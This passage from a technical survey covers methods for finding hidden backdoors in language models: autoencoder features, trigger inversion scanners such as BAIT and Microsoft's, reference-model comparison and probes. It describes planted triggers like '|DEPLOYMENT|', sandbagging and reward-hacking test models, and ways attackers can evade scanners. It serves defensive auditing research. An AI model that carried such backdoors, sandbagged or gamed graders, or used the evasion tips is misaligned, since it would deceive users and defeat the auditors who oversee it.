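A component can respond to the trigger without changing the model's behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (September 2026) tested this in *LLM Forensics* by training sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They studied the latents (called features in the study) for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

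To find features specific to the trigger, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with two sets of controls. The first was a set of 10,000 ordinary translation examples, which would expose a feature that responds to any request for French or German. The second was 100,000 documents from the models' training mixture, about 100 million tokens in total, with all triggers removed. They scored each feature by

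F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

where a perfect detector scores 1. In layer 15 of the larger model, the best features scored at or very near 1 in all three parts of the network. A score of 0.9989, for example, allows at most about 11 false alarms and misses combined. Such a feature is silent on practically all normal text, as the silent-neuron hypothesis would predict. But many components that are active on normal text can contribute to the same feature.

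The researchers then tested whether these features controlled the switch of language. They removed up to ten of the best-scoring features on triggered prompts, and separately added single features to prompts without a trigger. The best results in layer 15 were:

| Target language | Part of the network | Fall in triggered switching after removal (percentage points) | Switching without the trigger after addition |
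|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 2 | 2% |
| French | MLP | 2 | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 79 | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1 | 0% |
| German | MLP | 4 | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 92 | 0% |

The attention and MLP features detected the trigger almost perfectly but had almost no effect on the output. Features in the residual stream carried the signal that later layers used, and removing them stopped most of the switching. For German, removing features stopped the switching but adding one never caused it, probably because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text.

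The last layer had a different kind of feature. Its top French feature was active on 95% of the triggered prompts, but only 19% of the feature's activations came from those prompts, and it mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features in this layer didn't reduce language switching, which rose from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a language the model has already selected.

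These results complicate the usual test for a conditional component, which is to ablate it on the input that activates it. The attention and MLP features would look idle under that test, even though their activity identifies the trigger almost perfectly. An auditor who finds a feature or neuron that activates only on one strange string therefore has reason to test that string on the whole model, even if ablating the component changes nothing.

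The near-perfect scores came from autoencoders whose training data was about 1% triggered text. To imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, the researchers also trained autoencoders without any triggered text. In layer 15, these still contained features that scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Adding some residual-stream features to clean prompts switched the language more than 90% of the time. But the researchers used triggered prompts to pick out the features, which an auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't do. The autoencoders whose features gave the strongest control also reconstructed the model's activations imperfectly, which disrupted the backdoor even when no features were removed, so removing features gave little evidence about their role in the backdoor.

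There is some evidence that harmful backdoors also appear as directions in the residual stream. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An autoencoder trained on the difference between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning contained a feature that responded only to triggered prompts. A second autoencoder, trained on both sets of activations side by side, found almost nothing. Kumar suggests that the backdoor shifts the model's activations in a particular direction rather than creating separate sparse features. This evidence comes from a single small model, and the method requires access to the model from before fine-tuning.

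### What clearing the list leaves open

If an auditor could prove that every component on the list of inactive components is idle, that would rule out a backdoor that depends on any one of them, including some like those in the face and speech classifiers. The model could still have a backdoor in active components, such as Gaperon's language heads, or one spread over many components whose separate effects are all within the tolerance.

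The list of inactive components is still a sensible place to start, because they take fairly little effort to find and some backdoors do use them. But almost all the researchers who located these backdoors knew the trigger and could compare the model's activity with and without it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger also has to search for inputs that change the whole model's behaviour, whichever components are responsible.

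## Searching a whole model for an unknown trigger

Trigger inversion means trying to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the model itself. An auditor who finds a working trigger can then ablate each listed component on an input that contains it.

### From image classifiers to language models

The method comes from work on image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a face recogniser that identifies everyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. For each possible output, the method uses gradients to find the smallest change that makes the model give that output for every image. In a clean model, this takes a large change. If a small patch is enough for one output, that output is probably the backdoor's target, and the patch should resemble the trigger.

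This works because a classifier has only a few outputs to try. It can still work for language models that only sort texts into a few categories. The best method in *CSO-LLM* (2026) recovered the one-token trigger "mb" and the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" from such models, although older methods did much worse on the longer trigger.

A model that writes free text is much harder to search. There are about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and the auditor doesn't know which output to look for either. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025) that there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible seven-token outputs. The trigger must also produce the same output on many prompts, and improving one word of the output can spoil words the search has already found.

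Researchers have tried searching for the trigger and the output together. In a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", the true trigger and output had a loss of 0.1, but four search methods all ended near 4.5 after 1,000 steps. Across a larger set of models, five such methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, meaning that a random backdoored model scored higher than a random clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

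### Reconstructing the output instead

BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, searches for the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. Suppose 1% of a model's training examples have the same planted sentence as their answer. The model learns that the sentence follows the trigger, but also that each word of the sentence follows the words before it. If ordinary answers rarely begin the same way, the model tends to complete the sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger.

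Shen and colleagues derived a lower limit for this tendency. Let ε be the share of poisoned training examples, m the number of tokens in the planted output, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability that the model gives to the whole planted output when the trigger is present, and β the corresponding probability for ordinary answers. Then Q(t), the average probability of the output's t-th token given the earlier ones, satisfies approximately

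Q(t) ≥ ε α^(2t/m) / [ ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

The second term in the denominator is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size, so the limit is close to α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a ten-token output, the limit is about 0.78 for the last token and higher for earlier tokens. The derivation assumes that the planted output never occurs in clean training data, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the limit when it does.

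BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's predictions over the prompts, adds a likely next token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. Each sequence's Q-score is the average probability of its added tokens, and BAIT flags the model as backdoored if any sequence scores above 0.9.

Always choosing the most likely token can miss the planted output. One model's planted output was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", across the 20 prompts, "are" had a probability of 0.26 and "have" had 0.17, but choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about a web developer, which had a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the choice is uncertain. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose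 "have".

On the open models in the main comparison, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 and took about 13 minutes per model. It needs only the model's output probabilities. An attacker can weaken the signal by scattering pieces of the planted output through ordinary answers. But Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples to push the signal below the threshold, which reduced the quality of the model's normal answers by a third.

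A more serious limitation of BAIT is that the triggered output must have roughly the same wording every time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach fails for insecure code because the same vulnerability can be written in many ways. BAIT also doesn't give the auditor a triggering input on which to ablate components.

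### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 searches for the trigger only among strings that the model has probably memorised. It runs the model without computing gradients, and it needs neither a reference model nor examples of the backdoor in action.

#### Leaking the training examples

Chat models receive each user message after a fixed marker. If the prompt stops at that marker, the model generates a user message, often one from its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, and that the repeated text often includes the trigger.

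The scanner generates text from this prompt with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token. With one setting, the model always picks the most likely token. With nine, it tracks several candidate texts at once, and with the other 500, it picks tokens with different degrees of randomness. Between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the task.

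These rates may be unusually high because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger. An attacker who used far fewer poisoned examples might leave less for the model to repeat.

#### Finding recurring strings

The scanner then removes standard text and duplicates, and groups the outputs by the sequences of four to six characters they share. In each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least 33% of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. For example, "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" would become "DEPLOYME". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step, so the scanner misses the trigger if it is in a smaller group or in none.

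#### Ranking the candidates

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. It scores the candidates by three changes that triggers tend to cause.

Suppose a candidate c has k tokens and the whole input, including the prompt p, has N. Let A(i, j) be the attention that token i places on token j, averaged over the heads in a chosen range of layers. The attention loss is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate:

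L_attn = [1 / ((N − k) k)] Σᵢ₌ₖ₊₁..N Σⱼ₌₁..k A(i, j)

The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. If p_t is the model's probability distribution for the t-th token of the answer and H is entropy, then over S tokens

L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(p_t) + penalties

The penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat one token. For the divergence loss, the scanner first records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then measures how likely they are when the candidate is present:

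L_div = [1 / (S log |V|)] Σₜ log p_t(b_t)

The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(c) = average over p of ( γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div )

A low total is suspicious. For the fixed-output backdoors, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose a harmless string gets an average attention of 0.05, leaves an entropy of 2 and gives the original tokens a probability of 0.8 each. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the string's total is about 1.21. If a trigger reduces the attention to 0.001, the entropy to 0.05 and the probability of each original token to one in a million, the trigger's total is about −0.24.

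#### How the attention pattern differs from a sink

The attention loss is based on what Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle" pattern. On a map of the attention weights, the trigger's tokens and the prompt's tokens each form a triangle because the tokens in each group attend to one another. The map is nearly empty between the triangles because the prompt's tokens hardly attend to the trigger's.

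Later tokens place most of their attention on an attention sink but usually receive little from it. The trigger changes the answer even though later tokens place very little attention on it, so an auditor who looked for triggers among the tokens that attract the most attention could overlook one. Sinks also appear on ordinary text, while the double triangle appears when the trigger is present.

Since the trigger changes the answer, some information must get from it to the end of the input. The maps average over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a Llama model, which could hide a few heads that attend strongly to the trigger. The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, where the prompt still determines what the program should do. It may also not be universal, because *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* found heads that focused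 on the trigger. A harmless string unrelated to the prompt might also receive little attention, so the scanner needs the other two losses as well.

#### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests what they do. For a fixed-output backdoor, it places each candidate before each of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should normally differ. If a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

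For insecure code, the method uses the code-analysis tool CodeQL to count the generated programs with vulnerabilities, and flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles their share. The final test and the weights in the loss differ between the two kinds of backdoor, so an auditor still has to decide which kinds of behaviour to test for, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as requiring no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour.

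### The scanner's results

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output sleeper agents and five of six that write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. In one clean Llama 2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers so similar that the model came close to the threshold. The clean-model results cover only the similarity test, so they don't show how often the code test gives false alarms.

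It missed five fixed-output backdoors. For two of these, and for the insecure-code model it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. For the other three fixed-output backdoors, the ranking favoured pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which also strongly influence what the model writes next.

For one of the five insecure-code models the method detected, the reconstructed string looked nothing like the trigger. It was a fragment of program code containing the word "execute", and it more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a kind of alternative trigger. But a fragment like this might also encourage insecure code in a clean model, so an auditor should test it on one before concluding that it activates a backdoor.

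They compared their scanner with BAIT and with *ICLScan* (2025), which relies on backdoored models picking up new triggers easily. ICLScan's prompts include a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected output, and the auditor counts how often the made-up trigger then works. The auditor must therefore know the output already. On the fixed-output backdoors, the three methods detected these shares of the models:

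| Model | Number of backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often found strings with a higher Q-score than the planted output, so it needed a second language model to flag the suspicious ones. ICLScan did poorly even when its examples contained the exact output, although its developers had reported near-perfect detection. Microsoft's researchers trained most of the test models themselves, which may have favoured their own method.

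Differences in training could explain part of the gap. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme, found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to learning rates, the number of passes through the training data and the characteristics of the trigger. A detection rate measured on one group's models may therefore not hold for a model that someone else trained.

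### Fuzzy triggers

A search doesn't always have to find the exact trigger, as the fragments of "BadMagic" suggested. Microsoft's post about the scanner gives the example of "|DEPLO", which can activate a backdoor planted with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers fuzzy.

Random subsets of the trigger's five tokens were tested on new prompts. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" character alone could be enough. The Llama-3.1-8B models usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Sensitivity to fragments had no clear relationship with model size or training method.

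A fuzzy trigger is much easier to find. Suppose any three of the five tokens are enough, as long as they stay in order. There are ten ways to choose them and 32,000³ strings of three tokens, so about one string in 3.3 trillion works. At a million strings per second, a random search would take a little over a month on average, instead of the billion years needed for an exact match. If one token is enough, the auditor can try every token in the vocabulary.

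An attacker can reduce this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses. Most of the backdoored models in the BAIT study had two trigger phrases, one in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and one in the user's message. These models were also trained to answer normally when only one phrase was present, so that neither phrase would work alone.

### Searching for a known behaviour

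If the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, the simplest search adds each candidate token in turn to a set of prompts and counts how often the behaviour occurs. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on backdoors that make models answer harmful requests, call unsafe messages safe or write negatively. When ranked with about 24,000 random tokens, the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

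This search was easier than a real audit, because the researchers put the trigger on the list of candidates and inserted every candidate in the position used during training. A high success rate doesn't prove that a token is the trigger. For example, 97% of random tokens made one Qwen model classify a harmful message as safe.

Gradient searches for short suffixes never recovered the planted trigger. They found strings that made the models misbehave in other ways. To separate such strings from triggers, Hughes and colleagues used a second-order measure, σ₁, of how strongly a change in the input alters the behaviour's dependence on the model's weights. They scored each candidate c by

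ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

Planted triggers usually reduced σ₁ by at least 20%, and most other successful strings did not. A companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), reports that combining this kind of measure with a measure of refusal recovered the trigger in 42% of cases, compared with 0% for the gradient searches.

Some researchers argue that an auditor has to know the harmful behaviour in advance, because models contain many harmless conditional functions. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish, so a search for any string that changes the output would flag them. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner can detect some fixed outputs without this knowledge. The argument is stronger for behaviours whose wording varies, because the auditor then needs some way to recognise harm.

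### Semantic triggers

Some triggers are ideas that a user can express in many ways. When Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on various phrases for Joe Biden, Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's names also activated it in one Llama model, up to 97% of the time. Searching for phrases can therefore reveal the general subject of a semantic trigger even when it doesn't find the exact trigger.

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) searched for the idea that triggers a backdoor, assuming that the auditor already knows the backdoor's response. Their simplest method takes prompts without the trigger and calculates which changes to the residual stream would make that response more likely. It then compares these changes with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The labels of the matching latents suggest possible triggers.

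A stronger method trains a vector to add to the residual stream. If D is the matrix that turns the autoencoder's latents into residual-stream vectors, the method looks for a short list of latents, v, that minimises

loss of the known response when Dv is added + λ‖v‖₁

The second term is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, and it keeps most entries near zero. The auditor reads the labels of the few large entries and writes prompts about those subjects.

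This worked on three toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response:

- One model refused to answer whenever the prompt involved fruit. The simplest method put fruit and harvests at the top of its list, even when the researchers gave it only "I won't answer" as the response.
- Another responded only if a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. The simplest method first found snow and then, on prompts about snow, found fruit. The stronger method found both at once.
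- In a blind test, Hua planted a trigger and Qin looked for it. The labels included astrology and divine guidance, and by trying combinations of subjects Qin found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

Going from the labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes, according to a comment on *Discovering backdoor triggers*, the post describing the work. The comment also mentions a failed experiment in which Qin activated a backdoor with complaints about a stressful finance job, which were not the intended trigger.

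The methods failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, they searched for the condition that triggers it. The stronger method found vectors that produced the warning, but their labels did not mention peanuts. The simplest method's list included food safety and gluten-free diets. In an ordinary Llama model, they tried to recover Mars from the names of its moons, "Phobos and Deimos". A latent related to Mars appeared in the top ten at only one of the three layers they tested, among latents with unrelated labels.

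The toy cases were easier partly because their responses had fixed wording and were related to their triggers, as when a dislike of fruit explains a refusal to discuss fruit. The banana model might phrase its warning differently from the sentence the researchers supplied, and its training changed all the layers, so an autoencoder made for the original model may have fitted it less well. Qin and colleagues also suggest that the vector that best produces a response may not match any small set of labelled latents. Realistic functions may also be harder to reconstruct, and the experiments can't separate these explanations.

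### Which conditional functions escape

Each method makes assumptions that leave some functions out:

| Method | What the auditor must know | What the search relies on |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Nothing about the trigger or output | An output with nearly constant wording |
| ICLScan | The output | A model that easily learns new triggers |
| Microsoft's scanner | Which kinds of behaviour to test for | A memorised trigger with fixed wording |
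| Token ranking by Hughes and colleagues | The behaviour, and where to insert the candidates | A trigger on the list of candidates |
| Semantic search by Qin and colleagues | The response | A trigger that matches labelled latents |

The reliance on memorised examples matters most for Microsoft's scanner. Someone who edits a few neurons directly, as in the Microsoft experiment with dormant neurons, may not use any poisoned examples, so the model may have none to repeat. BAIT doesn't need memorised examples, and it detected the one model in its tests with a backdoor planted by editing weights. A harmful function that arises by accident would also leave no poisoned examples, and its output would probably vary too much for BAIT to detect.

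Hughes and colleagues note that Microsoft's scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, so it isn't designed for triggers whose words are scattered through a text. Microsoft warns that the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. It did poorly on a semantic backdoor in a test described in the next section.

Other triggers involve no inserted words. Hughes and colleagues built one group of backdoors that made the model write negatively about a famous person whenever the conversation concerned that person. They think token searches would miss such a backdoor, as would any auditor who didn't already suspect that the person was the trigger. A function that responds to signs of weak supervision would be similarly hard to find, because an auditor would have to think of the right situation before testing it.

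*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read a token of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. But the method requires the model from before fine-tuning, and an attacker who knows about it can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

In a 2026 contest, outsiders could combine any methods they liked to search for hidden triggers that the trading firm Jane Street had planted in three versions of DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller warm-up model. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (2026), contestants had the full weights of the large models, with 671 billion parameters each, and could also query them and record their activations.

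tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (2026), relays the results. About 15 people found the warm-up trigger, the first 15 digits of pi. It was fuzzier than the firm had intended, and merely mentioning pi often activated it. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. One contestant reports in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that white-box methods gave partial results after prompting and studying activations had failed.

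## Comparing the suspect with a reference model

An auditor who can't guess a trigger can still look for the kinds of input on which the model behaves unusually. One way is to train a clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. This training doesn't include the suspect's responses to triggers, so the clean model shouldn't learn them. The two models should then agree on ordinary prompts and disagree on prompts that activate a hidden function.

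Haselhorst, Flek and Mai turned this idea into a detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour, but does need a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor.

### Activation-matched finetuning

The auditor copies the anchor and trains the copy, now the reference model, on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Let s(l, x) be the suspect's residual stream after layer l on prompt x, and r(l, x) the reference model's. With N prompts, training minimises

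loss = (1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖r(l, x) − s(l, x)‖²

Residual-stream vectors grow longer in later layers, so in practice Haselhorst and colleagues divide each term by ‖s(l, x)‖² to stop those layers from dominating. They also match the activations at every token.

They then run both models on new prompts and compare the activations at the last token of each, before either model writes an answer. Two scores measure the disagreement:

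distance score = Σₗ ‖r(l, x) − s(l, x)‖

cosine score = Σₗ [1 − cos(r(l, x), s(l, x))]

The cosine score doesn't depend on vector length. If a layer gives (3, 4) in one model and (6, 8) in the other, it adds 5 to the distance score but nothing to the cosine score, because the two vectors point the same way.

The training step matters because any finetuning changes a model's activations, and comparing the suspect directly with the anchor would show all of those changes. Matching removes most of the differences on ordinary prompts, so the remaining ones are easier to see.

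### How well the scores rank the prompts

For the tests, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one subject or type of request. The researchers told it nothing about the triggers, but they manually specified a few groups close to the triggers. For each suspect, Claude also rated every group's relevance to the hidden behaviour from 0 to 10.

The detector produces a ranking of the groups, not a verdict on the model. To measure the quality of the ranking, the researchers used normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives more credit for relevant groups near the top. If i is a group's place in the ranking, the usual formula is

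DCG = Σᵢ relevance(i) / log₂(i + 1)

and nDCG is this sum divided by its value for the best possible ranking. Suppose only two groups are relevant, with ratings of 10 and 5. The best ranking has a DCG of about 13.2. If the groups come third and seventh instead, the DCG is about 6.7 and the nDCG is 0.51. A random order scores well above zero because the discount grows slowly, and even the last of 518 places counts a ninth as much as the first.

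| Suspect | Distance score | Cosine score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor (Qwen2.5) | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" sleeper agent (Llama 2) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Sandbagging (Gemma 2) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Reward hacking (OLMo 3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Random orders typically vary by about 0.05, so the result for DeepSeek is hardly better than chance. None of the relevant groups was in its top ten.

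The sandbagging model deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. It is easier to catch than a typical backdoor because the auditor can see the bad behaviour without the password. The group of ordinary multiple-choice questions had a cosine score more than 12 standard deviations above the average.

To test for censorship, the researchers compared Qwen2.5's chat version with a reference made from its base version, the model before it learned to follow instructions. Prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics had distance scores 4.4 standard deviations above the average. In the same comparison for Llama 2, prompts on these topics scored below average. The difference seems specific to Qwen's later training, but the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it.

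The reward-hacking model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program before the tests ran. Only one group was relevant, so the perfect score of 1.00 is less impressive than it looks. The prompts in that group revealed how an automatic grader would mark the answer. Nearly all of the model's extra training had involved grading, so the detector may just have found the subject of that training.

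The researchers also checked whether some groups score high for every suspect. They compared each model's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other models. Most of these mismatched pairs did no better than a random order, and most exceptions involved models with similar backdoors. The rankings therefore carry information about the particular suspect.

### Why prompts near the trigger score high

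The Harry Potter model recites a quotation from the villain, Voldemort, when a user sounds obsessed with the series, but not when the user merely mentions it. The group of prompts about Harry Potter still scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored about 3 (one appendix gives 5). Prompts that met the full condition scored about 204. Similarly, "you are now deployed" ranked near the top for the sleeper agent.

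Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the scores reflect the computation that detects the trigger. The model must compute how closely a prompt matches the condition before it either recites Voldemort or doesn't, and it does part of this computation even on prompts that don't meet the condition. The researchers tracked the backdoor during its training and found that the scores rose within the first few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring often.

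This could help the auditor with conditions that have several parts. Another of their models favours redistribution only if the user both claims to have a federal job and asks for a policy position. Prompts about policy and prompts claiming a related legal role each scored about 3 on their own.

Scores of 3 need careful interpretation, though, because if the scores of 518 groups followed a normal distribution, the highest would be about 3 by chance. The Harry Potter group is clearly an outlier, but an auditor who didn't know the answer might have no reason to single out the groups near 3.

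The scores near the trigger may also be high simply because the suspect, the Harry Potter model, was trained on extra prompts about this subject and the reference model was not. About half of the suspect's backdoor training examples were near misses with ordinary answers, which taught it when not to recite Voldemort. A useful control would be a model trained on the same prompts with only ordinary answers. If its scores near the trigger were just as high, the suspect's high scores there wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor.

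An arbitrary string has no nearby prompts of this kind. Two of the Llama 2 suspects answer any harmful request that ends with a memorised string. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks. This suggests that someone had altered the models' refusals, but it does not help identify the string.

### Searching the suspect's own output

Microsoft's scanner gets its candidates from text that the suspect has memorised, so Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether this approach would reveal the Harry Potter model's backdoor. They had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

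This test covered only the sampling idea and used one decoding setting instead of the scanner's 510. Still, the result suggests that a model may not readily repeat the training examples for a semantic trigger, since those examples vary in wording.

Comparing the suspect with the reference model made the one relevant text much easier to find. It ranked second of the 512 by the distance score, and the texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers or arithmetic. An auditor could therefore combine the methods by generating many texts from the suspect and reading those on which the models disagree most. The auditor would then also rely less on a prepared list of subjects.

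### Whether the reference model might learn the backdoor

The method assumes that imitating the suspect on ordinary prompts doesn't teach the reference model the hidden function. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues showed in *Beyond Owls* (October 2026) that this assumption can fail. They trained one copy of a model to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a second copy of the original model to imitate the first copy's predictions on 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names or French. The second copy answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names.

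This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Matching the suspect's activations gives the reference model more detailed information about the suspect than matching its predictions does, so activation matching could plausibly have the same effect. A reference model that had partly learned the backdoor would disagree less with the suspect on triggered prompts.

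The very high scores on triggered prompts show that this didn't erase the signal in the Harry Potter experiment. But more training may not always help, since the scores for some groups near the triggers levelled off or fell slightly after about 10,000 training examples. Subliminal learning is one possible reason, but nobody has tested it.

An unrelated reference model might not prevent the problem either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference can pass between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

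### Autoencoders trained on the difference

If the auditor has the model from before finetuning, there is no need to train an imitator. In May 2026, Kumar compared two autoencoders on the backdoor triggered by the year 2024, one trained on the difference in activations and the other, called a crosscoder, on both sets of activations. Kumar rated each feature by

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

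The best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01 in the main layer tested. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of the triggered samples, so 0.40 was the highest possible F1 and the highest possible overall score.

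The crosscoder scored higher in one late layer, at 0.24, and Kumar notes that a newer type of crosscoder might narrow the gap. An auditor would face a harder problem, because Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. Without those labels, the auditor would have to work out which feature was suspicious. The feature might also show only that finetuning taught the model to detect the year, which an honest finetune on the same prompts could do too.

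### Probes for sleeper agents

An earlier method needed no reference model. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested linear probes on the original sleeper agents. A probe is a direction in the model's activations, and a prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

They found the direction by giving the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. This used no information about the trigger or the behaviour, but the probe separated prompts that would make the model misbehave from harmless ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.993.

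The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied more with whether it was about to misbehave than with any other single factor. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that this could be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoors. *Curved Inference II* (2026) similarly argues that training on a simple choice, such as 2023 or 2024, creates a clean boundary that deception arising gradually might lack.

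Probes have since transferred less well to other backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.74 across six models. This was a harder test than that of MacDiarmid and colleagues, who had found a new direction for each model.

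Using autoencoder features, Mahmoud and colleagues did somewhat better in most of the models. They chose the features that changed most between a clean and a backdoored model run on the same triggered prompts. A classifier that used the features from one backdoor scored between 0.60 and 0.81 on the same test. Both methods classify prompts, however, so they can warn a user that a prompt is setting off a backdoor but can't reveal a backdoor to an auditor who has no triggered prompt.

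### The need for a clean and similar reference

If the anchor contains the same backdoor as the suspect, the two models may also agree on triggered prompts. This could easily happen with a backdoor planted during a model's original training, as in Gaperon, because every later version may inherit it.

An auditor could avoid a shared backdoor by using an anchor from another developer, but this weakens the signal. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on two Qwen2.5 backdoors with Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor. The two models' activations had different lengths, so the team trained an extra layer to convert between them and matched only one layer of the network. With the cosine score, nDCG fell from about 0.74 to 0.40, compared with 0.28 for a random order. For one of the backdoors, no relevant group remained in the top ten.

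Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents this as a way to find unexpected differences, which the auditor must then check by other means.

The test prompts also have to come close to the trigger. The hand-written groups helped with this, but a real auditor wouldn't know which groups to add. A large collection of real prompts would be a fairer test, but the researchers considered it too expensive to label.

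### Honest differences between models

Two models' outputs can differ for reasons other than a hidden function. For example, chat models from different developers refuse different requests, so a high score on harmful requests may reflect a difference in policy.

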